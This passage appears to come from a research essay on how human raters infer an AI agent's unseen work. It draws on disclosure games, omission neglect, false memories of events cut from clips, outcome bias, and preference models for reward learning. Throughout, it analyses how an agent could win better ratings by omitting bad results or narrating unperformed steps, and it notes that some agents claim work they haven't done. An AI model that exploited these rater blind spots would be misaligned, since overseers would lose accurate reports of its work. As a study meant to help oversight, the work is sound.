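| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Economists call this process unraveling, and it ends with buyers correctly treating silence as proof of the worst quality. The argument assumes that buyers can trust any claim a seller makes, that disclosure is free, that the seller certainly has the information, that buyers know what the seller wants, and that buyers follow the reasoning through every step. Every one of these assumptions can fail for an agent's report.

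A rater can check an agent's claim that its tests passed by opening the log or rerunning the tests, but a rater with only a few seconds per comparison won't. An agent with a bad result can therefore claim a good one instead of admitting the bad result or leaving it out.

Disclosure also has a drawback if the user wants a short summary, because every extra line makes it longer. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a small disclosure cost does not rule out unraveling, though it may also allow other outcomes. In the five-level example, suppose proving the quality costs 0.6. If buyers assume a silent seller has a 1, a seller with a 2 still gains by paying, since 2 − 0.6 is 1.4. But if buyers value a silent seller's product at 1.5, the same seller stays silent, which makes 1.5 the correct estimate. Once the cost exceeds 1, a seller with a 2 never discloses, so full unraveling is impossible.

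Sometimes even the smallest cost prevents full disclosure. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) analyses senders who have an accurate observation of something that keeps changing, and who can certify how old the observation is. Each extra day matters less as the observation ages, so senders certify fresh observations and stay silent about stale ones. An agent that last ran the tests several edits ago is in a similar position.

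The rater may not know whether the agent had anything to report. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this doubt makes it possible to hide bad news. Suppose one seller in five doesn't know the quality and has to stay silent. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent too and be mistaken for them. The average quality among silent sellers is about 2.08, so a seller with a 2 has no reason to speak. But if an agent could have run the tests and didn't, the rater should count that against it. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite pointed out, also in 1985, that sellers may avoid testing their products so that nobody can demand the results.

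The motive can also be unclear. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes that in many settings people would rather not stand out. For example, a buyer who reveals how much they want something may be charged more. Training on ratings pushes an agent towards reports that raters like, which resembles the seller's motive. But a report can also be bare because the agent was told to be brief.

A rater who assumed the worst whenever an agent left something out would often be wrong. The average quality of the runs in which the agent stays silent is a better standard, and experimenters can compare raters' guesses with it.

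### Guessing a secret number

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, turned the five-level argument into a laboratory game. In each round, a computer put participants into pairs and drew a secret number from 1 to 5 for each pair. The sender saw the number and chose whether to report it. The software filled in the report, so senders could not lie. The receiver saw either the number or a blank, then guessed the number. Receivers knew that a blank meant the sender had chosen not to report. Jin and colleagues describe the game at length in a 2018 working paper.

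For a number n and a guess g, the payoffs in points were:

Receiver: 110 − 20 × |n − g|^1.4

Sender: 110 − 20 × |5 − g|^1.4

Receivers therefore wanted to be accurate, while senders wanted receivers to guess high whatever the number was. The instructions explained this to everyone. The 324 participants played 45 rounds each.

Senders reported 11% of the 1s, 45% of the 2s, just over 80% of the 3s and more than 90% of the 4s and 5s. Unraveling began at the top, as the theory predicts, but stopped before it reached the 2s. Among participants who kept the same role throughout and got no feedback, the numbers that senders withheld averaged 1.73, while receivers' guesses averaged 2.24. A receiver who drew no conclusion from the blank would have guessed 3. Receivers' average neglect was therefore about 0.40 on Enke's scale, where 0 is a full correction and 1 is none.

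Participants also said what they believed about the other side. Senders in this group thought that receivers guessed 2.27 on average after a blank, which was almost exactly right and made it sensible to hide a 2. Receivers were less accurate. They thought senders reported only 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was 42%, and they also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. As a result, they overestimated how often a blank hid a middling number. As in Enke's experiment, most individuals were close to full scepticism or full naivety rather than to the average.

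The error persisted when there were ten possible numbers instead of five, and receivers' losses were about as large in an extra round with payoffs multiplied by ten. In a second sample of 212 people in New York, Jin and colleagues found that receivers guessed 0.45 too high after a blank, compared with 0.48 in the matching sessions at Harvard. Kindness towards senders doesn't seem to explain the error. When 26 of the New York participants guessed again with no sender's earnings at stake, their guesses rose by 0.2. The rise was not statistically significant, but it may mean that some of them had been guessing low to punish senders for staying silent.

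### What feedback teaches

One group in the main experiment learned the secret number and their earnings after every round. Both groups in this table switched between sending and receiving, so this feedback was the only planned difference between them.

| Rounds | Guess after a blank, no feedback | True average | Guess after a blank, with feedback | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 2.46 | 1.88 | 2.19 | 1.90 |
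| 16–30 | 2.25 | 1.83 | 1.90 | 1.62 |
| 31–45 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

By the last 15 rounds, the receivers with feedback made almost no error on average. Senders adapted as well, and in the last five rounds they reported two thirds of the 2s and all of the 3s.

Feedback had not helped in Enke's experiment, where an error could look like bad luck. But in the number game, a blank hid a 1 or a 2 about 85% of the time, so a receiver who guessed 3 kept seeing the same mistake. The feedback group may have learned to guess low without learning how senders behaved. After all 45 rounds, they still believed that senders reported 32% of the 2s, when the true figure was 50%.

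Statistics about senders were no substitute for seeing individual outcomes. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed participants how often everyone in their session had reported and withheld each number, then had them play five more rounds. Guesses after a blank did not fall, and the 2018 analysis found no significant change in guesses or in reporting. In an earlier column for VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, the same researchers had described this kind of summary as effective.

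### When a report includes one fact and omits another

An agent's report usually covers some things and omits others. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) suggests that people handle such partial reports even worse than blank ones. In the study, 60 students played the game with one number and another 60 played it with two, all without feedback. The one-number version closely replicated the earlier result, with receivers guessing 2.25 after a blank when the true average was 1.79.

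In the two-number version, the sender could reveal both numbers, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each separately. Senders revealed exactly one number in 37% of rounds, and in 87% of those cases the hidden number was no higher than the revealed one. Receivers guessed about 2.60 for the hidden number, although the true average was 1.83. On Enke's scale, that is a neglect of about 0.66, compared with 0.38 in the one-number version. Farina and Leccese had expected receivers to be more suspicious, since a 4 next to a blank suggests that the sender is hiding something.

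When asked directly, receivers expected the hidden number to be 2.44 if they could see the other one and 2.36 if they could see neither, no real difference. They also gave a fairly large probability to the hidden number being higher than the visible one. They seem to have treated the two disclosure decisions as unrelated, even though the same person made both.

Senders made the opposite mistake. They thought receivers would guess 1.75 after seeing one number and a blank, so they revealed 33% of the 1s and 2s, up from 17% in the one-number version. This was more than was in their interest. They were cautious because they imagined a sceptical audience, whereas an agent that learns from actual ratings learns how its real audience responds.

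Similarly, in an experiment by Jesal Sheth, competition between senders led them to hide less, but receivers' guesses about what remained hidden did not become significantly more sceptical.

Receivers' interpretation of silence also depends on what they would like to believe. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) reports disclosure games in which receivers were less sceptical than usual when the sceptical reading threatened their self-image, but no more sceptical than usual when it flattered them. A user who suspects that their own muddled instructions would be to blame for a failure may therefore be slow to read an agent's silence as a sign of failure.

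### Films that critics did not see

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they release one without doing so, a practice known as cold opening. Audiences should conclude that such a film is probably poor. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) tests whether they do, using all 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States from 2000 to 2009. Studios cold-opened 163 of these films, which critics later ranked about 32 percentile points below the others on average.

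Among films with similar ratings, budgets, advertising, stars and numbers of cinemas, those that opened cold earned about 20% to 30% more at the domestic box office than those that critics had reviewed in advance. If audiences had fully allowed for the missing reviews, cold opening would have made no difference to revenue. Filmgoers also rated cold-opened films lower than the critics' scores would predict, which suggests that they had expected something better.

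This evidence is weaker than the laboratory results. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) estimated the premium at 10% to 30% but warned that studios may choose to cold-open the kinds of films that benefit from it. The premium was clear only from 2006 onwards. However, an earlier version of the paper, which covered 856 films, found no premium in foreign markets or DVD sales. Reviews would normally have been available by then, which fits the explanation that audiences were missing information. Studios cold-opened about 6% of films in the years up to 2005 and about 18% in the years after, possibly because they had noticed the opportunity.

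### Shoppers who overlook a gap and shoppers who mark it down

The blank in the number game was obvious. Consumer researchers have studied what happens when nobody points out missing information, and their findings seem to conflict. Some studies found that people rate a product lower when a detail is missing, while others found that they draw no conclusion. Failing to notice or allow for missing details is called omission neglect, and it can leave people with strong opinions based on weak evidence.

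Side-by-side comparison makes gaps easier to see, but doesn't ensure that people judge them consistently. *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* (Kivetz and Simonson, 2000) described three products by three attributes and left out one value for each, so that any two products could be compared directly on only one attribute. People gave that attribute too much weight. With laptops, 62% chose A over B and 64% chose B over C, yet 79% chose C over A. Different people made each choice, so differences in taste could partly explain this cycle. But when 94 people made all three choices themselves, 28% showed the same cycle and only one person showed the reverse.

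When people explained their choices in writing, they held a missing value against a product in 20% of cases when it was behind on the shared attribute, but in only 10% when the same product was ahead. They explicitly dismissed the missing value as unimportant in 12% of cases when the product was ahead and 1% when it was behind. One person choosing a health club said that driving time was "really not a question" if the workout was good. People seem to form a tentative preference from what they can compare, then interpret the missing information to support it. This could explain some of the conflicting findings in the literature, because the same missing value can count against a product or be dismissed, depending on which product people already prefer.

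*Mind The (Information) Gap*, by Sah and Read, reports six experiments in which consumers did not distinguish between deliberate and accidental gaps in what sellers disclosed. Even when consumers noticed that an omission was deliberate, they made charitable guesses. Prompts helped, but their effect depended on the wording, even when the prompts were logically equivalent. A summary of the Harvard Business Review article *Missing Product Information Doesn’t Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* concludes that people may not become suspicious unless something strongly flags the nondisclosure.

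People can be even more generous when they blame their own memory for a gap. INSEAD Knowledge's *Comparison Shopping in the Age of Information Overload* describes research in which participants who believed they had forgotten a detail about a product often inferred it from their overall impression, even when the opposite inference was more logical.

*Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people spot omissions more often when they think concretely and when the decision is close at hand. Kivetz and Simonson found that missing values had less influence on buyers who considered how important each attribute was before choosing, and on those who enjoy thinking hard. Experts should notice more omissions because they know what a complete description contains. But they may still fail to correct for what they notice, as the Colombian police captains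 did when they neglected reporting rates they had been shown.

### How raters will probably read an agent's omissions

These predictions carry the findings over to AI agents, and the numbers in them are rough.

Raters will most often miss omissions when they judge one free-form report at a time and have no firm idea what it should contain. In the earlier bug-fix example, a rater who misses the omission still gives a probability of 0.7 that the tests ran and passed, instead of 0.21. Programmers may miss it less often than other users, because they expect to read about tests. But hardly anyone will notice that a report fails to mention a deleted backup or a changed permission, because reports don't normally mention such things.

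Raters who do notice the omission will still tend to be charitable, especially if the rest of the report is good. If they neglect the omission as much as receivers in the one-number game did, their average belief will be about 0.4. If the report gives good news about other parts of the job, then judging by the two-number game, it will be nearer 0.53. Both figures may be too low, because participants in those games knew that the sender had the information and had chosen to hide it, whereas a rater can usually think of an innocent reason for the omission, such as a request for a short summary. After scrolling through hundreds of lines of transcript, a rater may also assume that the test results were in there somewhere and guess them from a good general impression.

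An omission is most likely to hurt an agent's rating when a competing report includes the missing item and the agent already looks worse on something the rater can compare. If two agents both report how long they took but only the slower one gives test results, many raters will prefer the faster agent and decide that the tests don't matter much. If the slower agent is the one without test results, they will treat the omission as a reason to reject it. Comparisons like this could even produce circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each pair is judged on whatever both reports include.

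A fixed template that prints "Tests: not reported" should make raters harsher, as should asking them directly what is missing. Raters will then sometimes penalise an agent that ran the tests successfully but didn't say so. The penalty is not a reasoning error if it matches how often there turns out to be a problem when a report leaves something out.

Raters should grow more sceptical when they soon find out what an omission was hiding. A developer who approves a fix and sees the build fail ten minutes later gets the kind of feedback that worked in the number game, while a contractor who compares transcripts and never hears how the runs turned out doesn't. Even the developer will learn only about omissions with quick and visible consequences, which a skipped security check may not have. Jin and colleagues make the same distinction between whether a cereal is crunchy, which a customer discovers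 at breakfast, and whether a restaurant's kitchen is clean, which a customer may never find out.

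## Predicting belief when part of a sequence is missing

When part of a sequence is missing, people fill the gap with whatever makes the visible parts fit together, and they sometimes remember seeing what they only inferred. Raters face such gaps when a screen recording skips ahead, a transcript omits tool calls, or a clip stops before the task is done. Psychologists have studied similar gaps using films of people kicking balls, television dramas, and cookie crumbs on a floor plan. Applying those results to AI agents is an extrapolation. Only the research on unfinished clips, covered last, includes judgements of an artificial agent, which was simulated making deliveries on a grid.

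### A kick that nobody saw

In *Event completion*, Strickland and Keil (2011) showed 58 people six films, each about 30 seconds long, of someone launching or throwing an object, for example kicking a ball or putting a golf ball. In half of each person's films, the researchers had cut out the moment of contact or release, which took a little over a third of a second. After each film, participants looked at 10 to 12 still pictures, including one of the moment of contact, and said whether each had appeared in the film.

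The participants were in three groups. The first group then saw the object in flight. The second group saw something irrelevant from the same scene, such as a person walking. The third group saw the same footage as the first, but in four or five segments played in reverse order. Strickland and Keil then repeated the experiment with 58 people and new films. The table shows how often people said they had seen the contact when it was missing.

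| What the film showed | First experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| The object in flight after the gap | 74% | 55% |
| Irrelevant footage after the gap | 51% | 28% |
| The first group's footage in reverse order | 47% | 27% |

The groups did equally well on other pictures that had not appeared in the films, so the first group was not simply more inclined to say yes. The false memories also formed quickly. In the first experiment, 78% of the answers were wrong when the contact picture came first in the set, about a second after the film ended.

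The difference between the groups is more informative than the percentages, because each person judged only two or three incomplete films and, in the first experiment, about half of the answers were wrong even when nothing implied a kick. Footage of the object in flight raised the share of wrong answers by 23 to 28 percentage points in both experiments.

Inferring the kick is reasonable, because someone who swings a leg at a ball that then flies off almost certainly kicked it. The mistake is to remember the inference as something seen, and this matters more when the inference is less certain. For example, a screen recording might show an agent filling in a payment form and then cut to the receipt. A rater may remember the agent pressing the "Pay" button, although the agent could have sent the payment through a script that bypassed the confirmation page. The experiment gives less reason to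 expect raters to falsely remember the agent checking the amount, because a receipt doesn't imply that anyone checked it.

### What triggers the false memory

Warning people about the gap does not prevent the error. In *Filling the gap despite full attention*, Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019) told 64 students which moment might be missing from short clips of a professional football match. In half of the clips, the researchers removed the last 160 milliseconds before a change of camera, including the moment when the player touched or released the ball. In one version of the task, the students pressed a key as soon as they saw the contact, and in another they answered after the clip.

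In both versions, the students reported more contacts that the clip did not show when the next scene was a natural continuation, such as the ball in flight, than when it was unrelated. They detected real contacts equally often in both cases, and their confidence did not drop specifically on the clips that misled them. In an earlier study by the same team, elite referees, players and novices all filled in missing contacts, so expertise did not prevent the error.

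People could fill the gap by predicting the kick from the player's run-up or by inferring it afterwards from the ball's flight. To test this, Papenmeier and colleagues ran the task with another 40 students and replaced the second scene with a blank white screen in half of the trials. They reasoned that students who predicted the kick would make the extra errors even with the blank screen, since they still saw the run-up. But the students made the extra errors only when they saw the natural continuation, which suggests that they inferred the kick from what came after it.

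Kominsky, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, investigated what the footage after a gap must show for people to fill in the missing event. They first showed 206 people animations of unfamiliar contraptions launching a ball, with the moment of launch left out. People falsely reported seeing the launch 71% of the time when the next shot showed the ball hitting something, and 38% of the time when it showed an unrelated event. People therefore didn't need experience with that kind of event to fill in the gap.

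A second experiment, with 272 people, tested the influence of seeing the ball separately from that of seeing its effects. False reports averaged 65% when the ball was visible after the gap and 38% when it was not. Showing a consequence of the launch, such as a toppled cylinder, made no significant difference. In a third experiment, with films of real actions, Kominsky and colleagues found that people still filled in the gap when a dart had turned into a ball of paper by the second shot. Skipping about a second of the object's flight reduced false reports from 78% to 68%. These results suggest that people fill in the gap mainly because they can follow an object's path across it.

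Boger and Strickland (2025) argue in *Object persistence explains event completion* that even a continuous path is unnecessary. Across eight experiments, 317 adults watched two-second animations in which a ball started moving and the view then switched to a goal. The ball appeared in both halves, one half or neither. Participants then saw two frames, one with the ball and one without, and chose the one they remembered.

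People often added the ball to the half where it had been absent. In the first seven experiments, they did this 12 to 35 percentage points more often than with animations that never contained a ball. The effect persisted when the ball jumped from place to place, the film ran backwards, a wall blocked the way to the goal, the second half took place in a different room, or a blue monkey's head replaced the ball. It disappeared when the wrong frame contained a different object from the one in the animation. Boger and Strickland conclude that seeing an object creates a lasting memory of it, which people extend to the rest of the event. People also added the ball to the second half about as often as to the first, which is hard to explain by backward inference alone.

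This does not settle the dispute, because the experiments measure different things. Strickland and Keil asked people to recognise an action, while Boger and Strickland asked whether an object had been in view. The result of the final experiment also has a simpler explanation, since anyone who had seen only a ball could reject a picture of a monkey's head because there had been no monkey. Persistence may therefore explain why people add objects, but not fully explain why they add actions.

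The competing theories make similar predictions for many screen recordings. A rater is most likely to fill in a missing step when the same file, window or robot arm is visible before and after it. Practice may help raters. In Boger and Strickland's experiments, accuracy on animations that showed the ball in only one half rose from 59% on the first trial to about 88% on the last. But those participants answered the same simple question every time, whereas the gap can differ from one agent run to the next.

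Most agent transcripts are text, and readers fill gaps too. Strickland and Keil describe older research in which people read that Dorothy poured water on a bonfire and that the bonfire went out. They were quicker to confirm that water extinguishes fire than people who had read that she poured the water next to the bonfire. The first group had already made the connection to understand the story. A rater who reads "edited the configuration file" followed by "the service is running again" will likewise probably infer that the edit fixed the service, even if the service restarted for another reason.

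### Assuming that an action worked

Readers also tend to assume that an action achieved its purpose, but the strength of this assumption depends on the verb. In an online experiment, 16 speakers of British English read short scenes, each with a goal and an action. In one scene, the narrator needed to secure a leaking jar and pressed the lid. Participants rated, on separate scales, how likely it was that the jar had stopped leaking and that it was still leaking. The verbs came from four classes that the linguist Leonard Talmy proposed.

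| What the verb describes | Examples | Average rating for success | Average rating for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical action with no built-in goal | press, kick | 65% | 39% |
| An action that usually achieves its goal | wash, wipe | 74% | 28% |
| An attempt with an uncertain result | investigate, hunt | 53% | 52% |
| A result | seal, clean | 83% | 19% |

Success was therefore the default for "pressed" and "washed", although neither word guarantees it, but not for "investigated".

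A second experiment suggests that the same expectation can distort memory. In it, 102 people read scenes that stated whether the action had succeeded. A day later, they saw only the sentence describing the action and tried to recall the outcome. When the action had failed, they were right 77% of the time for verbs like "investigate", but only 63% for verbs like "press" and 65% for verbs like "seal". When it had succeeded, they were right about 71% of the time whatever the verb.

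This evidence is limited because only 16 people gave the likelihood ratings, and they read very short first-person stories with no reason to distrust the narrator. Expecting success isn't necessarily an error, since most attempts to wash a shirt do clean it, and the experiment had no true success rate to compare the ratings against. The memory results are more clearly errors, because those participants had read the real outcome the day before.

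If the pattern carries over, a rater who reads "I patched the login function" will be more likely to believe that users can now log in than one who reads "I investigated the login failure". This could happen even if both agents made the same change and neither tested it. The first rater would also more easily overlook the missing test results, having already assumed a good outcome.

### Guessing the past from what people mention

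A longer gap may contain many events, so people need clues about what happened in it. In *Temporal asymmetries in inferring unobserved past and future events* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 36 people watched roughly two-minute segments of the television drama *Why Women Kill*. After a segment, they wrote what they thought had happened just before it or what would happen just after it. Another 37 people did a similar task with the series *The Chair*.

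People were not clearly better at guessing the previous segment of a story than the next one. They were better at guessing the past when correct guesses about more distant parts of the story also counted. In the first experiment, guesses about the past contained 1.6 times as many events that occurred in the story as guesses about the future did, and about a third as many events that never happened. In the second experiment, they contained four times as many events that occurred and about half as many that never happened.

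Dialogue explains much of this advantage. Characters in the first series referred to past events 52 times and to future events 30 times; in the second, the counts were 46 and 7. In the first experiment, the odds that a participant would correctly guess a past event were about 13 times as high if a character had mentioned it. Mentions also helped people guess neighbouring events that nobody had mentioned. In the second experiment, however, this result appeared only after Xu and colleagues reordered the events by storyline, which they had not planned to do. They also analysed 24 million references to the past or future in conversations, films, novels and television shows, and 56% were about the past.

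When a rater can't see an agent's tool calls, the agent's messages can play the same role as dialogue. If the agent writes, "Now that the backup is finished, I'll update the database," the rater will probably assume that a backup took place, and perhaps also that the agent saved it somewhere safe and checked that the file was complete. The rater then bases their account of the unseen work largely on what the agent said.

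This was a good strategy in the television study because the references that Xu and colleagues counted matched events that occurred in the story. An agent's narration may not match what happened, since some agents claim work they haven't done. A false passing remark may also be harder to catch than a false claim in the final report, because the rater uses the remark to make sense of everything else. Xu and colleagues did not test that possibility.

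### Reconstructing a route from crumbs

People can also infer events from physical evidence, and under the right conditions they do it very well. An observer may have to work from what someone left behind, as a rater does when opening an agent's output folder. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) point out in *Traces of Our Past* that theories of social understanding often focus instead on how people read others' appearance and behaviour.

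Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 people plans of small rooms. Each room had up to three doors, possible destinations in three of its corners and a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. Participants judged which door the visitor had used and which corner they were heading for. The researchers compared the answers with a model based on Bayes' rule:

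P(door, goal | scene) ∝ P(door, goal) × Σ P(scene | route) × P(route | door, goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and Σ adds up the results for every possible route. For each door and goal, the model accounts for the routes a visitor might take and how likely a visitor on each route is to leave crumbs in that spot. It assumes that visitors take efficient routes and are equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point along the route.

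Suppose the visitor's destination is known and the two possible doors are equally likely at first. The only efficient route from the first door covers 5 squares, and the only efficient route from the second covers 10. Both routes include the square with the crumbs. The chance of finding crumbs on that square is 1/5 for the first route and 1/10 for the second, so the first door is twice as likely as the second, with a probability of 2/3.

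People's average answers closely matched the model's, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. A simpler statistical model, which used features such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner, had a correlation of 0.49. When another 40 people drew the routes they thought visitors had taken, the doors and corners in their drawings closely matched the first group's answers. A third group looked at two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been there. Their judgments matched the model's less closely, with a correlation of 0.76. Lopez-Brau and colleagues found the largest mismatches in scenes where the evidence only moderately favoured one answer.

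These results show that people can reason well about unseen behaviour when they have a good model of it. Much of that model came from the instructions, which stated that visitors were equally likely to use any door and walked directly to one goal. The high correlations also come from averaging 40 people's answers, so they don't show that each person was as accurate as the average.

Raters usually have to rely on their own model of how an agent works, and they may base it on how a person would work. When a human programmer leaves a tidy folder with one finished script, it suggests that they had a clear plan and carried it out. An agent could have produced the same folder by trying forty approaches, overwriting other files and deleting the failed attempts. A rater who interprets the agent's folder as they would a person's would then infer the wrong sequence of events.

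### How people judge a clip that stops early

The unseen part of a sequence may also be in the future. When raters compare clips of an agent at work, each clip may end long before the consequences of the agent's actions are clear. To learn from these comparisons, researchers need a theory of how people make them, and the usual theory leaves out everything that happens after the clip.

In that theory, each step earns a reward, which can be positive or negative, and raters tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. The total is the clip's partial return. For clips A and B:

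P(A preferred to B) = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns the difference x into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and larger differences bring the probability closer to 0% or 100%.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable effects, it is:

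Regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

V is the total future reward a perfect agent would earn from a given position. Under this model, the probability of preferring A is logistic(regret of B − regret of A), so raters favour the clip with less regret.

In one example, an agent must reach a goal on a grid and loses one point per step. Two clips each start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In clip A, the agent moves towards the goal and ends three steps away. In clip B, it moves away and ends seven steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts a 50–50 choice. The regret of A is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while the regret of B is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose A about 98% of the time.

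The models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a wall but not yet hitting it, and another of a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The second car loses points for the scrape, so partial return predicts that raters will prefer the car about to crash, while regret predicts that they will prefer the car that escaped. When both clips show complete runs from the same start to an end state, and every action has a predictable effect, the models agree because there is no unseen continuation to judge.

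To test the models on real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, to compare clips of the simulated delivery agent. The agent earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for running into a sheep. It also lost one or two points per move, depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks adjusted the score. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial return model did. When the researchers learned reward functions by assuming regret, the resulting agents also tended to perform better on the real task.

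Using the wrong model can hide what people want. If every step in the grid example earned one point instead of losing one, the best strategy would be to avoid the goal and keep collecting points. But the partial-return model would still predict the same choices between clips of equal length, because the change adds the same amount to both totals. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret would be enough to identify the right behaviour, whereas unlimited choices based on partial return sometimes would not.

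The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it. This is plausible for a small grid with predictable moves, but less so for a complicated software project. When chance affects the result, the full version of the model scores each decision against the best available one, so the best decision has no regret even if it turns out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the researcher asks the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) follows up on this idea with attempts to make people's choices fit a chosen model.

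### Which continuation raters imagine

Later work has moved further from the idea that raters only add up what they see, but there is still no agreed replacement. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) accepts regret as the better description and examines what happens when developers treat regret-based choices as if they reflected partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has simulated raters compare whole runs, partly because labels based on the partial return of short clips do not match human judgements. Partial return still appeals to developers because it makes a reward function simpler to learn.

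Two newer models keep the partial return and add a forecast. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model that Marklund and Van Roy introduced in 2024, in which raters add the value of the clip's final position to its partial return to get the "bootstrapped return". *SP3O* (2026) similarly adds the value of the last state and action, on the grounds that people who watch a clip can extrapolate beyond it, and presents this as a compromise between partial return and regret.

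Unlike regret, bootstrapped return does not account for where the clip started. Suppose clip C starts ten steps from the goal and moves two steps closer, while clip D starts three steps from it and moves two steps farther away. Each step still subtracts one point.

| Model | Clip C | Clip D | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | Neither |
| Bootstrapped return | −10 | −7 | D |
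| Regret, where lower is better | 0 | 4 | C |

Raters face a similar choice when one agent makes good progress on a neglected project and another damages one that was nearly finished. They may prefer the second agent if they look only at where each clip ends, but will prefer the first if they notice where each clip started. Regret predicts choices better than partial return does, but we can't tell from that finding which kind of rater is more typical.

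*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It argues that people judge an unfinished sequence by imagining how it is likely to end. In its illustration, an evaluator can prefer a sequence that has earned nothing so far to one that has earned as much or more, if they expect the first to end well. The preference may reverse if they expect it to end badly.

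A rater's expectation can therefore be wrong even if every visible step is clear. Both regret and bootstrapped return value the end of a clip by what a perfect agent would do next, but the agent in the clip may not be that good. Suppose a clip ends as a coding agent opens the right file, and a successful repair is worth 100 points. A rater who imagines flawless work from there will value the position at about 100. If this agent completes the repair in only 40% of such cases and otherwise achieves nothing, the position is worth 40 on average. The rater will probably still prefer this clip to one in which another agent finishes a partial repair worth 60.

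## Predicting belief from the result, the manner and the visible effort

Raters also infer unseen work from how the job turned out, how hard the agent seemed to work, and how pleasant it was to deal with. These guesses are reliable only to the extent that the visible cues are related to the work itself. A program that runs correctly is some evidence that the agent tested it, but a friendly tone may not be evidence of any unseen work. Most of the research on results and effort studied how people judge doctors, gamblers, artists and websites, so applying it to AI agents is an extrapolation. The main evidence on manner comes from ratings of AI customer-service agents.

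### When a good result is evidence of good work

Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new database, and a rater who learns only that the move succeeded wonders whether the agent tried it on a copy first. Before learning the result, the rater would have put the chance of a trial run at 60%. Suppose also that moves succeed 95% of the time after a trial run and 60% of the time without one. By Bayes' rule, success raises the probability of a trial run to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.24), or about 70%. Failure would have been stronger evidence, lowering the probability to about 16%.

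Now suppose the rater wonders whether the agent made a backup, and again starts at 60%. A backup doesn't affect whether the move works, so success is equally likely with or without one, and the rater should stay at 60%. A rater who thinks "it went well, so the agent must have been careful" will be too confident. The same is true of many precautions, such as checking what is in a folder before deleting it, because they make a difference only on the rare occasions when something is wrong.

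Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that when a decision maker knew things the judge doesn't, the outcome is a clue to those things. A judge who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly. Judging by outcomes is most useful, they add, when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Raters who see little of an agent's run are often in this position. But a judge who has all the information the decision maker had can learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from its outcome.

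### Outcome bias

People still use the outcome even then, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either he or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or killed him.

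Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The students in the original study had rated every version, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

| Who decided | Original, success | Original, failure | Replication, success | Replication, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
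| Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

People seem to be influenced by outcomes even when they think outcomes shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but those seven still rated successes higher. Four students thought they had ignored the outcomes, but none had. In the replication, only 44 people said that outcomes shouldn't count, and their average ratings still differed by 0.75 between success and failure. Most of the others thought the outcome should count, so some of them may not have taken the question to be purely about the decision.

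The size of the effect probably varies a good deal. Aiyer and colleagues tested a single scenario, and in one of the original cases, about ordering a worthless medical test, the outcome made no difference. Neither study included people who heard no outcome, so we can't tell how much success raises a rating and how much failure lowers it. Hershey and Baron argued in 1992 that other studies of judgment by outcomes had failed to establish a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that the habit can be studied whether or not it is a bias. We can predict ratings without settling that question, but to call a rating mistaken we need to know what other information the rater had.

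Gambles are a cleaner test because no hidden information could explain the result. Baron and Hershey told 40 people about a man who turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the guaranteed $200 instead, they rated the decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so they were judging the choice partly by what would have happened otherwise.

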